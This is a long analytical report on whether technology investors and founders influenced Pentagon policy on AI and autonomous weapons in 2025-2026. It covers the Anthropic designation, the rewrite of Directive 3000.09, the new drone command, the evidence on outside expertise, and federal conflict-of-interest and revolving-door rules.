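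On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, so the designation under the second statute remained in force. Michael had already written on September 3, a week after Lin's ruling, that Anthropic was still a designated risk for the Pentagon and its contractors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). He was responding to comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes the administration as not entirely aligned on the company.

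### Who gained from the break with Anthropic?

OpenAI was the first to benefit, announcing a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer," which Amodei dismissed in a message to his staff as "safety theater." Outside the Pentagon, a partner whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

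Musk's AI company, xAI, also had a chance to influence the Pentagon's decisions. Hegseth gave a speech on the new AI strategy on January 12, three days after his memo on contract terms (Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026). He spoke at SpaceX's base in Texas, where Musk introduced the event (Department of War, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*), and announced that the Pentagon would add xAI's model, Grok, to its networks. He also complained that mergers among contractors had made it hard for new companies to win military business (Fox Business, *Hegseth announces push to make US leader in AI, drones and space*), which would have pleased investors in any defense startup.

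The industry as a whole did not gain from the ban. Several trade associations of government contractors told Lin's court that their members had lost contracts and feared similar treatment. Anthropic is also heavily backed by venture capital. Founders Fund, where Anduril co-founder Trae Stephens is a partner, helped lead the $30 billion investment that Anthropic announced two weeks before the ban. If defense tech investors had controlled the decision, some of them would have hurt their own investments. Investors in OpenAI or xAI had the opposite interest, so it makes little sense to treat investors as one bloc.

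### Was it Michael's decision?

Michael is the obvious person to examine because he came from technology investment, conducted the negotiations, and wrote the memo that contained the government's whole rationale.

The dates weaken the case against Michael. Trump and Hegseth announced the ban on February 27, three days before he wrote his memo. On March 4, a day after the date on the formal designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" and attached new contract language. Lin concluded that officials had been negotiating with the company while publicly punishing it. Michael, the official with a background in investment, was still trying to make a deal after the president and the defense secretary had announced the ban. The verdict on the ban is therefore "unsupported," even though he supplied the paperwork for it.

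The Pentagon had asked for the contract term in the fall of 2025, months before Hegseth's memo, when Michael was already overseeing its AI work. Michael could have proposed it or insisted on it. Hegseth may also have wanted it himself. In his 2024 book *The War on Warriors*, he had complained about lawyers and rules that, in his view, restricted soldiers too much, and an order that removes suppliers' limits is consistent with that. An official with no connection to technology investment might easily have taken the same position, because people have long argued, for reasons unrelated to investments, that companies should not decide how a military fights.

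Investors could also have influenced decisions through the White House. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House's adviser on AI, publicly accused Anthropic in October 2025 of scaring people to get regulation that suited it. Trump's post announcing the ban called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company." Amodei told his staff that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept to its limits. Sacks may have encouraged Trump's hostility, but Trump could have disliked the company's politics without his influence.

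Several records could settle whether investor ties affected the contract term: the drafts of the January 9 memo, Michael's calendar from September 2025 to March 2026, his list of recusals, and the reports he must file when he trades shares. They could show whether he had a financial interest in one of Anthropic's competitors, or discussed the term with a competitor's executives, before the Pentagon decided on it.

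### The order to rewrite the directive

The names of the people who drafted Trump's June order to update Directive 3000.09 are not public, so no one can link the order to investors. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, it also rescinded Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security. Trump's order gave the Pentagon 120 days to change its purchasing procedures so it could bring in advanced models quickly, and required White House officials to plan a dedicated range for testing AI. Faster purchasing would help AI companies, and the range could help testers find faults in their products.

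The order can plausibly be explained without investors' influence. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, before most of his Pentagon appointees had arrived. Liang observes that Hegseth's January instruction on "any lawful use" already implied that the Pentagon would reconsider its earlier restraints. By June, the government had spent three months in court with a supplier that objected to autonomous weapons.

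The new version of the directive will provide better evidence than the order. Hicks signed the last one as deputy secretary. If the same office signs the next, the decision will fall to Stephen Feinberg, who co-founded Cerberus. He has used his authority for the benefit of a particular company before. In March 2026, he made Palantir's Maven Smart System a "program of record," which gives it a stable place in the budget. He said commanders need it to fight and win wars, while a former senior defense official saw a lack of transparency (DefenseScoop, 2026). In August, he told the Pentagon to provide nearly $244 million for Palantir products without disclosing what they were, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (2026).

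These decisions were about money and did not loosen any rule on autonomous weapons. Troops were using Maven every day in operations around the world, which is a good reason to fund it. The decisions do show how much Feinberg can do with a memo. The Department of War's January strategy also requires the Pentagon's leading AI projects to report progress every month to him and to Michael, so both men see early which rules are delaying a project.

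Some changes to the directive would suggest investor influence more than others. Venture-funded companies would benefit most from rules that let them use their own test results or let a finished commercial drone permanently skip the first round of review. Traditional contractors would gain less from either. A rule that gave commanders more freedom to use weapons already in service would help the armed forces but do little for a startup. If the new text mainly contained changes that favor venture-funded companies, and the drafts showed that Feinberg's or Michael's staff had proposed them over the objections of the military and the testers, the claim of investor influence would no longer be unsupported.

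### Autonomous Warfare Command

Owen West leads the team setting up the command and will help decide how it buys drones, which matters to companies that sell them. Vincent reports that West and his deputy described the mission as "integrating the Joint Force and industry" to build unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers.

But months earlier, officials and senators without investment careers had reached conclusions similar to his. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee had recommended a robotics and autonomous systems command in its draft of the defense policy act. In July, Hegseth had placed two of the Pentagon's drone organizations under a single manager, according to the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*.

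The Senate committee wanted a command that trained forces, wrote doctrine, and sent its systems into operations through the existing combatant commands. Hegseth's version would have its own budget and purchasing powers. That difference needs explaining, because a drone maker's investors would care most about purchasing power.

West may have wanted a command with its own purchasing powers because of his time in finance as an energy trader, or because he had held a Pentagon post overseeing special operations, whose command already has such powers. His deputy, Max Strasiser, who signed the same memo on how to set the command up, is a Navy SEAL who led the development of unmanned boats, aircraft and containerized systems. Strasiser's agreement does not prove that West was disinterested, since Hegseth presumably chose both men because they shared his aims, but it weakens the claim that only someone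 from Wall Street would want such a command.

Former Pentagon officials who talked to Turse criticized the plan on other grounds. One expected it to become "a fiasco financially," and another thought the Pentagon's bureaucracy would resist it. Waste is a danger when an organization can spend quickly with little oversight, whether or not the person in charge once worked for a bank.

The verdict is "possible" because West has a real role in the part of the plan that matters most to companies, and nobody outside the Pentagon knows when he first became involved. If he or his staff at the Defense Innovation Unit drafted the section on purchasing powers before Hegseth announced the command on September 30, he did more than carry out Hegseth's decision. The drafts, his ethics agreement and the unit's correspondence with companies that summer would show when he became involved.

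### Project Meridian

Investor and founder ties are clearest in this study, since Musk's and Luckey's companies could sell what it recommends. Emil Michael is commissioning it through an outside organization. Stanciuc reports that the findings are due by January 28, 2027, in a public report with a classified annex, and that academic, policy and industry experts will support the directors.

Hegseth said that the study was not about policy, but in his memo he told the directors to propose ways to start developing, testing and fielding the weapons they recommend. A proposal on how to test an autonomous weapon is close to a proposal on policy.

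The directors had different records on military technology. Luckey started a company to build autonomous weapons and has argued for them ever since, so Hegseth knew what advice he would get. Gingrich, the third director, has written and spoken about military technology since the 1980s. Musk's position has changed. In 2015 he signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, but by early 2026 SpaceX and xAI were competing to build software for autonomous drone swarms. A change of mind that leads to new business looks worse than a long-held belief, although many people with no such business interest also changed their minds about drones after Russia invaded Ukraine.

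A panel without founders would very probably also recommend large numbers of autonomous drones, since Hicks and the Senate committee both wanted them. The founders are more likely to affect the details, such as whether the Pentagon should favor a few expensive aircraft or thousands of disposable ones, and whether the companies or government ranges should do the testing. So far they have recommended nothing publicly, so there is no decision to attribute to them. Earlier drafts of the report, MITRE's record of which directors withdrew from which topics, and the minutes of the discussions on testing would show what each founder had changed, but the public report alone would not.

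### Ukraine, China, Iran and the president

The war in Ukraine and competition with China best explain why both administrations wanted large numbers of cheap autonomous systems. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Pushes AI, Autonomy, Golden Dome in Defense Plan* reports that Hegseth said the war in Ukraine shows autonomy is already reshaping combat, and that he referred to recent visits to defense technology companies in the same answer. He may have learned about Ukraine partly from people who sell drones. The lesson would still be correct, and generals in countries without an equivalent of Silicon Valley have drawn it too.

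Neither explanation accounts well for what changed between 2023 and 2026. China was a rival in both years, and the fighting in Ukraine had already shown the value of cheap drones when Hicks kept senior review in place. Something else must explain why the Pentagon later decided that suppliers could not set limits and that a board should waive requirements that slow down AI.

The campaign against Iran began too late to explain most of these decisions. It started on February 28, 2026, the day after Trump and Hegseth announced the ban on Anthropic and seven weeks after the "any lawful use" memo. The war probably affected later decisions. The appeals court considered the conflict when it left the second designation in place, and a president at war had more reason to want suppliers who could not refuse him. Hegseth's language about the new command also fits a war in which the military was spending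 heavily on expensive missiles. He compared those missiles to bolts of lightning and said the military also needed "steady wind and rain," meaning large numbers of cheap drones.

President Trump's own preferences explain the differences best. He has removed regulations throughout the government, including in fields where defense investors have nothing to gain, and he wanted the Pentagon to move faster. He signed the June order. Hegseth shares Trump's impatience with rules and owes his position to him.

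Investors may still have played a part under this explanation. Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024. The president's eldest son, Donald Trump Jr., is a partner at 1789 Capital, a venture firm that has invested in Anduril and SpaceX. If people like these persuaded the president or shaped his choice of officials, investors influenced the policy without any career move at the Pentagon. Nobody has shown that this happened. But evidence for the president's role is not necessarily evidence against investor influence, and a study that looked only at Pentagon careers could miss the most important conversations.

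The wars and the rivalry with China are an especially poor explanation for Hegseth's May 2025 order to halve the operational testing office. A military that expects to fight China with autonomous drones has good reason to find out whether they work. Hegseth said the cut would remove duplication and save money. Established and new companies waiting for test results had an interest in a smaller office, as did any official who simply thought the testers were slow. The order came before the Anthropic dispute, the Iran campaign and the new command, so the documents behind it would be easier to interpret than those from 2026. The most informative would be the first written proposal for the cut, showing who sent it.

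## How strong is the argument that the Pentagon needs this expertise?

The best defense of bringing founders and investors into the Pentagon is that they know things its own staff do not. A group chaired by David Berger, a retired general who had led the Marine Corps, made this case in January 2025 in *Strategic Edge*, a report that Michael Bloomberg commissioned (Berger, Bartok Touw and colleagues, 2025). *Strategic Edge* argues that talented innovators once wanted to work for the Pentagon but now find better resources and a culture they like better in private companies. Jobs in AI and cybersecurity also pay much more there. The officials who decide what the military needs often don't know what new technology can do, so they ask for slightly better versions of what they already have. The group wants "lateral entry," which would let experienced specialists start in responsible posts without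 working their way up.

The group also blames a lack of competition. A few large contractors dominate the big programs and have little reason to deliver early or cheaply. The Pentagon now takes 11 years on average to deliver a new capability, three years longer than when it began its latest reforms. Berger and his colleagues would reserve 5 percent of procurement budgets for companies outside the traditional industry, up from about 1 percent now.

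Defenders of moves out of the Pentagon can add that a retired officer knows what users need. She can tell a startup's engineers that soldiers wear gloves, lose radio contact and have no time to read a manual. A strict rule against outside interests could also exclude the people the Pentagon wants to hear from, because few founders would sell their companies to advise it for a few weeks a year.

Some of the people who make this argument would profit if the Pentagon accepted it. Kirsten Bartok Touw, a main contributor to the Bloomberg report, manages a fund that invests in aerospace startups, which would gain from a 5 percent reserve. Their financial interest is a reason to check the claims, but several of them hold up fairly well.

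### How scarce is the talent?

In 2021 the national AI commission chaired by Eric Schmidt called the Pentagon's lack of AI talent one of the greatest obstacles to its plans. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reported that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs required AI skills. The shortage is plausible, but nobody could say how large it was or which skills were missing.

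Better evidence exists for one small group, the Pentagon staff who promote responsible use of AI. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, describes an October 2026 GAO report on this group. Three of its ten authorized positions were filled as of February, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other work, such as guidance on generative AI, had taken priority.

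Low pay may explain some of those vacancies. Leaders' choices probably explain others, since Hegseth ordered the operational testing office to cut its staff by about half while the Pentagon was recruiting technology executives. In August 2025 Feinberg moved the chief AI office, which includes the responsible AI staff and had reported directly to the deputy secretary, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Emil Michael, who is responsible for speeding up the adoption of AI, now also oversees the office that issues guidance on testing it.

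The Navy provides the most direct evidence that people from industry want to help. Its new Innovation Unit is recruiting ten founders and chief executives as part-time officers to work alongside 15 reservists who already have jobs in Silicon Valley. Harper (2026), in *Navy's new innovation unit seen as key pipeline*, reports that about 300 people applied for the ten places. Ben Kohlmann, the Navy official in charge of personnel, said the Navy had limited money to compete with companies and that recruits could help while keeping their "private sector baseline."

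Three hundred applications show that many people would serve if they could keep their companies, but not how many would have applied if they'd had to leave. The Navy could find out by advertising ten full-time posts for the same skills and requiring recruits to give up their outside interests. Kalmenovitz and his coauthors estimated that tighter rules would deter very few people from federal jobs, but they did not study anyone comparable to a founder.

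### Officers who come back

Former officers' knowledge is valuable to the Pentagon as well as to startups. *Understanding the Revolving Door Phenomenon for Retired Mid-Grade Military Officers* (Hammond and Zayd, 2016) examines about 20,500 Army majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels who retired between 2006 and 2016. Hammond and Zayd, both Army majors, wrote the report as students at the Naval Postgraduate School. They see the revolving door as a way for the Pentagon to keep using "human capital," the education, training and experience it has already paid for.

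Between 30 and 40 percent of the retired officers returned to Pentagon work, about 5,200 as civil servants and 2,600 with contractors. Nearly all of the civil servants were still in those jobs in 2016. Hammond and Zayd conclude that there is no revolving-door problem among mid-grade officers, partly because these officers make up less than 2 percent of the Army's new civilian hires.

That share is a poor measure of influence, since one former colonel in the right office can matter more than a hundred in others. The study also covers no investors or policymakers, and it did not measure whether returning officers did better work than other recruits. More usefully, it found that two-thirds of those who came back did so as government employees. The Pentagon kept their knowledge by paying them a salary, and they did not need to own part of a supplier.

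Hammond and Zayd also noticed that more officers were returning through contractors and fewer through the civil service. They warned that the government might lose its investment to the private sector and become unable to do its own work. When a startup hires a former officer, the Pentagon may have to buy back knowledge it created. Companies may be paying for more than knowledge, since the startups Eliet-Doillet studied won almost nothing from a former official's old unit while the official was barred from contacting it.

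### What the Air Force learned from open competitions

The strongest evidence that outsiders know what can be built comes from a program that gives small research contracts to small firms. In *Opening up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) examined 21,365 proposals that 6,701 firms sent to the Air Force. In a conventional competition, the Air Force specified what it wanted, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

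The economists used a regression discontinuity design, which compares firms just above and just below a cutoff. Comparing all winners with all losers would be misleading, because better firms are more likely to win and would probably have done better anyway. Three government evaluators independently scored each proposal on its technology, its team and its chances of leading to sales. The Air Force added up the scores and funded the highest-scoring proposals first until the money ran out.

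Suppose there is money for 40 proposals, and the 40th scores 81 points while the 41st scores 80. The two firms are almost equally good, but only one gets a contract. If firms just above the cutoff later do much better than firms just below it, the contract is probably the reason. This comparison works only if evaluators can't manipulate scores to get a favored firm above the cutoff. Each evaluator scored alone, the budget determined the cutoff, and the economists found no suspicious cluster of firms just above it.

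The main comparison covers 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award before. The table shows, in percentage points, how much a first award changed a firm's chances of later success.

| Later success | Open competition | Conventional competition |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract from outside the program | +11.4 | no clear change |
| Venture capital investment | +12 | no clear change |
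| Patent | +8.9 | no increase |
| Unusually original patent | +7 | no increase |
| Another award from the same program | no clear change | higher, but uncertain |

The first estimate could be off by a wide margin, though it held up in many other versions of the test. The open awards also cost less, about $50,000 each compared with $150,000 for conventional ones. They attracted younger firms, but that does not seem to explain the result, because open award winners also did better among the 507 firms that had previously entered a conventional competition. Howell and her colleagues suggest that firms were offering useful technology that the Air Force had not known about, and that winning helped them convince investors that the military could be a customer.

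This is good evidence for letting new firms compete, but not for letting their founders or investors help write the Pentagon's rules. Military officers and government civilians judged both kinds of competition, and sometimes the same people judged both. The Air Force got outsiders' ideas by changing what it asked for, without putting the outsiders in charge.

The measures of success have limits too. A later contract counts as adoption even if it is for a different product, and venture investment counts as success because the program aimed to attract it. None of the outcomes shows whether a weapon worked in combat or attacked the wrong people. The research team also had ties to the Pentagon. Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Howell was an unpaid special government employee while she did the research. The team has published its code, so others can check the analysis more easily than they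 could check advice given in private.

### New firms and large contractors

Anduril is the example that best supports the argument about competition. Its first federal contract was an open award from the Air Force in 2019. By 2023 it had won at least $756 million in military contracts, and in 2024 the Air Force chose it over Boeing and Lockheed Martin as one of two companies to build a new kind of drone.

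The wider pattern is less dramatic. The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026) covers all the Pentagon's small-business research programs. Firms that have taken part make up about a third of all companies with Pentagon research contracts but receive only a little over 10 percent of the money. Among those that went on to win other large Pentagon contracts, 85 percent did research and only 15 percent sold products or other services for the military to use. When these small firms were acquired, nearly 20 percent were bought by top defense contractors, the companies they were supposed to challenge.

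The committee also found that firms that took part were 20 points more likely than a comparison group to win other Pentagon contracts. It cautions that this is a correlation. The firms differed from the comparison group in several ways, including their age and their success with private investors.

The two studies reach different conclusions about firms that win many awards. Howell and her colleagues see repeat winners in the conventional program as a sign that a closed group of companies lives off research grants. The committee found that firms with at least five early-stage awards were much more likely to win other Pentagon work, and it thinks these firms learn how to deal with the military. Both could be right, because Howell and her colleagues isolated the effect of a single award, while the committee compared firms that also differed in ability.

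Their disagreement bears on how much expertise the Pentagon needs in-house. A 2022 law required every part of the Pentagon with such a program to hold open competitions. The committee recommends making these competitions optional, because small agencies struggle to review so many different proposals. Considering a wider range of ideas requires more government staff who can judge them. Cohen, Feldman and Stern (2026) note in *Nurturing America's Seed Fund* that Congress renewed the programs in April until September 2031.

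More competition would not necessarily make autonomous weapons safer. Drone makers will compete to pass thorough tests if the Pentagon demands them, but they will compete on speed if that is what it mainly rewards. A startup that becomes very large may also want rules that suit it, as the older contractors do.

### What reviewers of a weapon need to know

Evaluating the loitering munition that searches a square of land for tanks takes different kinds of knowledge. A statistician can help estimate how often it will mistake a bus for a tank. After 300 realistic trials without a mistake, the statistician can say with 95 percent confidence only that the error rate is below about 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake, and even then the result applies only to conditions like those in the trials. A machine-learning engineer can judge whether software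 trained on pictures of tanks in a desert will recognize them in snow.

Other questions concern how people use the drone. Human factors specialists, who study how people work with machines, would ask whether an operator who has seen the software be right 50 times will still check it the 51st time. A lawyer trained in the law of war would ask whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. A soldier would know how many burned-out trucks, tractors and frightened drivers are likely to be in the square.

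An investor knows how to finance a factory and can often tell whether a company will deliver 10,000 drones on time. The Pentagon needs that knowledge when it buys weapons, but the knowledge helps with few of the questions in senior review.

Some of the appointees of 2025 and 2026 fit these needs better than others. Michael, who has a vote in senior review, spent most of his career on business deals, although he was once an aide to Defense Secretary Robert Gates. Feinberg, who can waive the review, spent decades in private equity. Michael Obadal and Owen West have military experience. The reservists probably know the most about machine learning, particularly Bob McGrew, who led research at OpenAI but has no vote on weapons. None of these people built a career in weapons testing, human factors or the law of war.

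Senior officials do not need to be experts in everything if their staff can advise them. The vacancies in the responsible AI team and the cuts to the testing office are therefore more worrying than any one official's lack of expertise.

Berger's group has a reasonable complaint about the testers. It says they are used to checking a finished product once, which suits a tank better than software that changes every few weeks, and that they exaggerate the risks of "good-enough" weapons. Continuous testing would probably be an improvement, but it would take more testers with software skills. The complaint therefore supports retraining the testing office's staff and hiring more people like McGrew to work there full time.

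Whether a weapon is "good enough" also depends on how much risk people will accept, and veterans disagree about that. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Intercepted radio messages, his snipers and his machine-gun team all placed the enemy in the same location, so he gave permission to fire. The location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

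Ramos thinks AI that combined the reports and pointed out contradictions might have prevented the mistake. But he opposes letting a machine decide whom to kill in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he thinks soldiers can judge intentions in a way software can't. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are simpler.

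His story also shows that experienced people with good information can still fire at the wrong target, so a fair test would compare the machine's errors with people's. His claim that AI cannot replace human judgment on the ground is a prediction, and AI has done many things that people confidently predicted it could not. His point about responsibility would still hold if the software improved, because a machine cannot answer to a commander for what it did. Neither founders nor generals have special authority on the question of responsibility.

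### Expertise without a stake

The Pentagon can get much of the knowledge it wants from people who have no financial interest in its decisions.

Temporary posts are one way for the Pentagon to get this expertise. In June 2026 it began recruiting technology specialists for two-year posts under the name War Force, part of a wider government program called Tech Force. Tucker (2026), in *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*, quotes a promise that they will have access to "policymaking and national-scale impact." A temporary expert's conflicts of interest depend partly on who employs them. A federal law lets universities and nonprofits lend staff to agencies for up to two years at a time. The Pentagon also has an exchange program in which a company lends an employee and keeps paying the salary, so the employee may be advising a customer of the company. A university researcher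 who studies how operators use drones will usually have fewer conflicts than an engineer from a drone maker, though some professors also consult for companies in the industry or own shares in them.

Federally funded research and development centers are a more permanent source of expertise. Nonprofits such as RAND, MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses run them under long-term agreements. The centers can see secret data, often pay more than the civil service, and are generally barred from competing with companies for contracts. But they depend on the Pentagon for money, which may make them reluctant to criticize it. They are also less independent if outsiders with a stake in the work help lead it, as Musk and Luckey do in MITRE's Project Meridian.

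An appointee can also sell everything before taking office. This is easier for an engineer with a modest number of shares than for a founder, who may have to sell a large stake in a private company at a low price or find no buyer at all. Selling does not remove an outlook formed over years in the industry, or the hope of going back. Still, the research on SEC lawyers and agency heads gives some reason to trust officials who have really left their companies.

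Founders can give advice in public without holding any post. For example, anyone can read the Bloomberg report's proposals and see that they come from writers who include a fund manager asking for more money for startups. The Pentagon could do the same with Directive 3000.09 by publishing a draft and inviting comments from drone makers, veterans such as Ramos and groups that investigate civilian deaths. The 2023 text is public, so people could debate the rules without revealing secrets. Test results for a particular weapon often would reveal secrets, so for those the Pentagon would need its own testers or the research centers.

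## What do ethics rules forbid, what do they miss, and what would reforms change?

Federal ethics law is much stricter about contracts than about policy. An official who owns part of a drone maker commits a crime by helping to award that company a contract. But most of the rules apply only to decisions about particular companies or a narrow group of them, so the same official may be free to help rewrite Directive 3000.09, which could be worth far more to the company. Some of the limits on jobs after government also cover companies that hold Pentagon contracts but not the funds that own those companies.

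### Financial interests in office

The main rule is section 208 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title. It bars executive branch officers and employees, including special government employees, from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter while they serve if they know they have a financial interest in it. Giving advice counts as taking part. The interests of a spouse, minor child or general partner count as the official's own, as do those of any organization the official serves as a director or employee, or is negotiating with about a job. A willful violation can bring up to five years in prison.

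The person responsible for an official's appointment can waive the rule by deciding in advance, and in writing, that the interest is too small to affect the official's integrity. For presidential appointees, the head of the agency can grant the waiver. The test is easier to meet for a special government employee on an advisory committee, because the agency need only certify that its need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. Anyone may request a copy of a waiver, though the agency can black out parts of it.

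The Code of Federal Regulations also exempts small holdings. An official may own up to $15,000 of stock in companies that are parties to a contract and still work on it. For a rule that affects a whole industry, the limit is $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 across all affected companies. These exemptions cover only publicly traded securities, such as Lockheed Martin stock. Even $1,000 of shares in a private company such as Anduril can disqualify an official, so on this point the law is stricter for people from venture capital.

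Under a separate regulation in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, an official should stay out of contracts, lawsuits and similar matters involving a firm he left within the past year if a reasonable person would question his impartiality. An ethics official can let him take part anyway, and need not record the permission unless he asks. If the firm gave him a special payment of more than $10,000 after learning about the government job, he must stay out of its matters for two years.

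Section 1117 of the defense policy act for fiscal year 2022 added a two-year rule on former employers for Pentagon staff. Congress told the Institute for Defense Analyses to review this and three other Pentagon ethics provisions, partly to find where they are inconsistent with other ethics law.

The regulation also covers some friendships. In one of its examples, a Pentagon employee who runs the tests of a new jet engine could reasonably decide to step aside because his lifelong best friend heads the division that makes it. Of all the rules, this one comes closest to addressing what Kwak calls cultural capture, but it relies on the employee to notice the problem and does not apply to general policy.

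Recent presidents added ethics pledges for their appointees. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*, a chapter in an online law textbook, compares those of Obama, Trump and Biden. Biden's pledge kept appointees away from matters involving a former employer for two years. It also barred most private meetings with that employer about official business, even on general policy. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, and did not replace it at the time. Just before leaving office in 2021, he had also canceled his own first-term pledge, which banned appointees from lobbying their old agency for five years. Pledges are a weak safeguard because a president can end them with a signature. Without Biden's, a former fund partner at the Pentagon may now discuss autonomy policy privately with their old firm.

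### What counts as a particular matter

The regulations define a particular matter as one focused on the interests of specific persons, including companies, or of "a discrete and identifiable class of persons." The Office of Government Ethics, in *The Nettlesome Question of Particular Matters of General Applicability* (2014), sorts official examples by how narrow the decision is. Fewer rules apply to broader decisions.

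| Kind of decision | Official examples | Rules that apply in office |
|---|---|---|
| About specific parties | A contract award, a license application, a lawsuit | Section 208 and the rules on former employers |
| About an identifiable class | Safety standards for trucks, rules for meat packers, early studies of a change to a missile system | Section 208 |
| Broad policy | Tax reform, the response to an invasion of an ally | None of these |

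The Pentagon's approval of one company's drone in senior review is plainly a decision about specific parties. A new version of Directive 3000.09 is much harder to classify, and none of the handout's examples concerns a policy on how the military may use a type of weapon.

A lawyer could argue that the directive is broad policy because it instructs the Pentagon's own staff, covers missiles, ships and aircraft from dozens of manufacturers, and affects soldiers, allies and foreign civilians. The Office of Government Ethics also advises that a group does not become an identifiable class simply because a decision focuses on it. There must be an independent reason to treat it as one, such as membership of one industry.

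There is also a reasonable argument that autonomous weapons policy is a particular matter. Truck safety standards count as one because they regulate a single industry, even though they protect everyone on the road. A rule on a type of medical device counts even if only three or four companies make it. Makers of autonomous weapons are at least as easy to identify as truck operators. The Justice Department observed in a legal opinion on section 208 that the statute's wording could easily cover general policymaking, but that the proceedings it lists suggest a limited number of affected interests.

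The details of a policy change would probably determine whether ethics rules treat it as a broad matter or a particular one. A new definition of human judgment for every weapon looks like broad policy, while a clause that lets privately funded drones skip the first round of senior review looks like a decision about a class of companies. An official might work on both in the same document, and the guidance for such cases is not entirely consistent. The Office of Government Ethics says it is generally unnecessary to break a broad matter into smaller parts, but the regulations treat health care reform as a broad matter and the part of the same bill that limits drug prices as a particular one.

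Even if the directive is a particular matter, section 208 applies only when changing it would have a "direct and predictable effect" on the official's finances. The regulations require a close causal link and a real possibility of gain or loss. A looser rule raises a startup's value only if the Pentagon then buys more drones and the startup wins some of the orders. An ethics lawyer could call that chain too speculative. The link would be much closer if the Pentagon had already set aside money and only the review was blocking the purchase.

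### Limits after leaving

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it forbids | For how long | Does it cover a job at a fund? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 207, specific cases | All former staff | Contacting officials for an employer about a contract or other case they worked on | For life | Yes |
| Section 207, old department | Generals, admirals and senior civilians | Contacting their old department to seek any official action | One year | Yes |
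| Procurement Integrity Act | People with key roles on a contract over $10 million | Taking pay from that contractor | One year | Usually not |
| Section 847 | Senior and purchasing officials | Taking pay from a contractor without first requesting an ethics opinion | Two years | Usually not |
| Section 1045 | Generals, admirals and civilian counterparts | Lobbying the Pentagon, or preparing others to do it | One or two years, by rank | Yes |

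Section 207, also in the U.S. Code, restricts former officials' contacts with the government but not the jobs they take. A former program manager may join the company whose contract she managed and work on that contract, provided she does not speak or write to the government on the company's behalf to influence the outcome. This ban on contacts lasts for life for the contract she managed, and two years for contracts that were merely under her responsibility in her last year. The lifetime ban covers only matters that involved specific parties at the time, so it does not cover Directive 3000.09.

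The one-year ban covers more subjects, because it applies to any request for official action, including a change of policy. It applies to officers ranked brigadier general (in the Navy, rear admiral) or above and to civilians paid at least 86.5 percent of a set rate on the government's executive pay scale, the threshold that Kalmenovitz and colleagues studied. For a former defense secretary, the ban lasts two years and also covers contact with top appointees in other departments. It does not apply to special government employees who served fewer than 60 days in their last year. The technology executives whom the Army commissioned as lieutenant colonels rank too low for the ban to apply.

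Congress passed the Procurement Integrity Act after Operation Ill Wind, a Pentagon corruption investigation made public in 1988. The Act's ban on taking pay from a contractor, in the U.S. Code's *Public Contracts*, covers former officials who chose the winner of a contract worth more than $10 million, managed it, or personally approved large payments under it. A former official who breaks the ban can owe $50,000 per violation plus twice the pay he received. The company can owe up to $500,000 plus twice what it paid or offered.

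Section 847 of the 2008 defense policy act requires certain former officials to ask a Pentagon ethics counselor for a written opinion on which restrictions apply to them before a contractor pays them, according to the DoD Standards of Conduct Office's *Advisory 08-03* (2008). The section itself does not bar them from any job. The Department of Defense's *DoD RFO Deviation Part 3* kept the requirement when the Pentagon rewrote its contracting rules in December 2025. The opinions go into a database that the Pentagon had still not published a decade after the law passed.

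Section 1045 of the 2018 act is the strictest of these rules on indirect influence. It covers both lobbying contacts and the behind-the-scenes work that supports them, according to the law firm Wiley's *2018 NDAA Imposes Sweeping New Revolving Door Restrictions on Lobbying Activities* (2018). Three- and four-star officers must wait two years before doing either, and lower-ranking generals and admirals must wait one. But POGO writes that "plenty is still permitted." A retired general may sit on a company's board, advise its engineers on what soldiers need and tell a fund which startups to buy, as long as the work does not support lobbying of the Pentagon.

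### Why a fund can fall outside the contractor rules

The Procurement Integrity Act and section 847 both cover pay that a former official receives from a contractor. A venture fund normally has no contract with the Pentagon, though the company it partly owns does. A lawyer might argue that a fund with a controlling stake is an affiliate of the contractor. But the Act's pay ban allows former officials to work for an affiliate that does not make the same or similar products, and a fund does not make drones.

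Lawmakers wrote these rules after scandals in which large contractors hired or bribed officials directly. A contractor that hires an official is usually also the company that gains from the official's decision. A venture capital firm is separate from the contractors it funds, but carried interest lets the official share in their gains without being on their payroll.

The rules on contacts do not have this gap, because Section 207 applies to calls a former official makes on behalf of any other person, including a fund. Section 208 also covers officials negotiating for a job at a fund.

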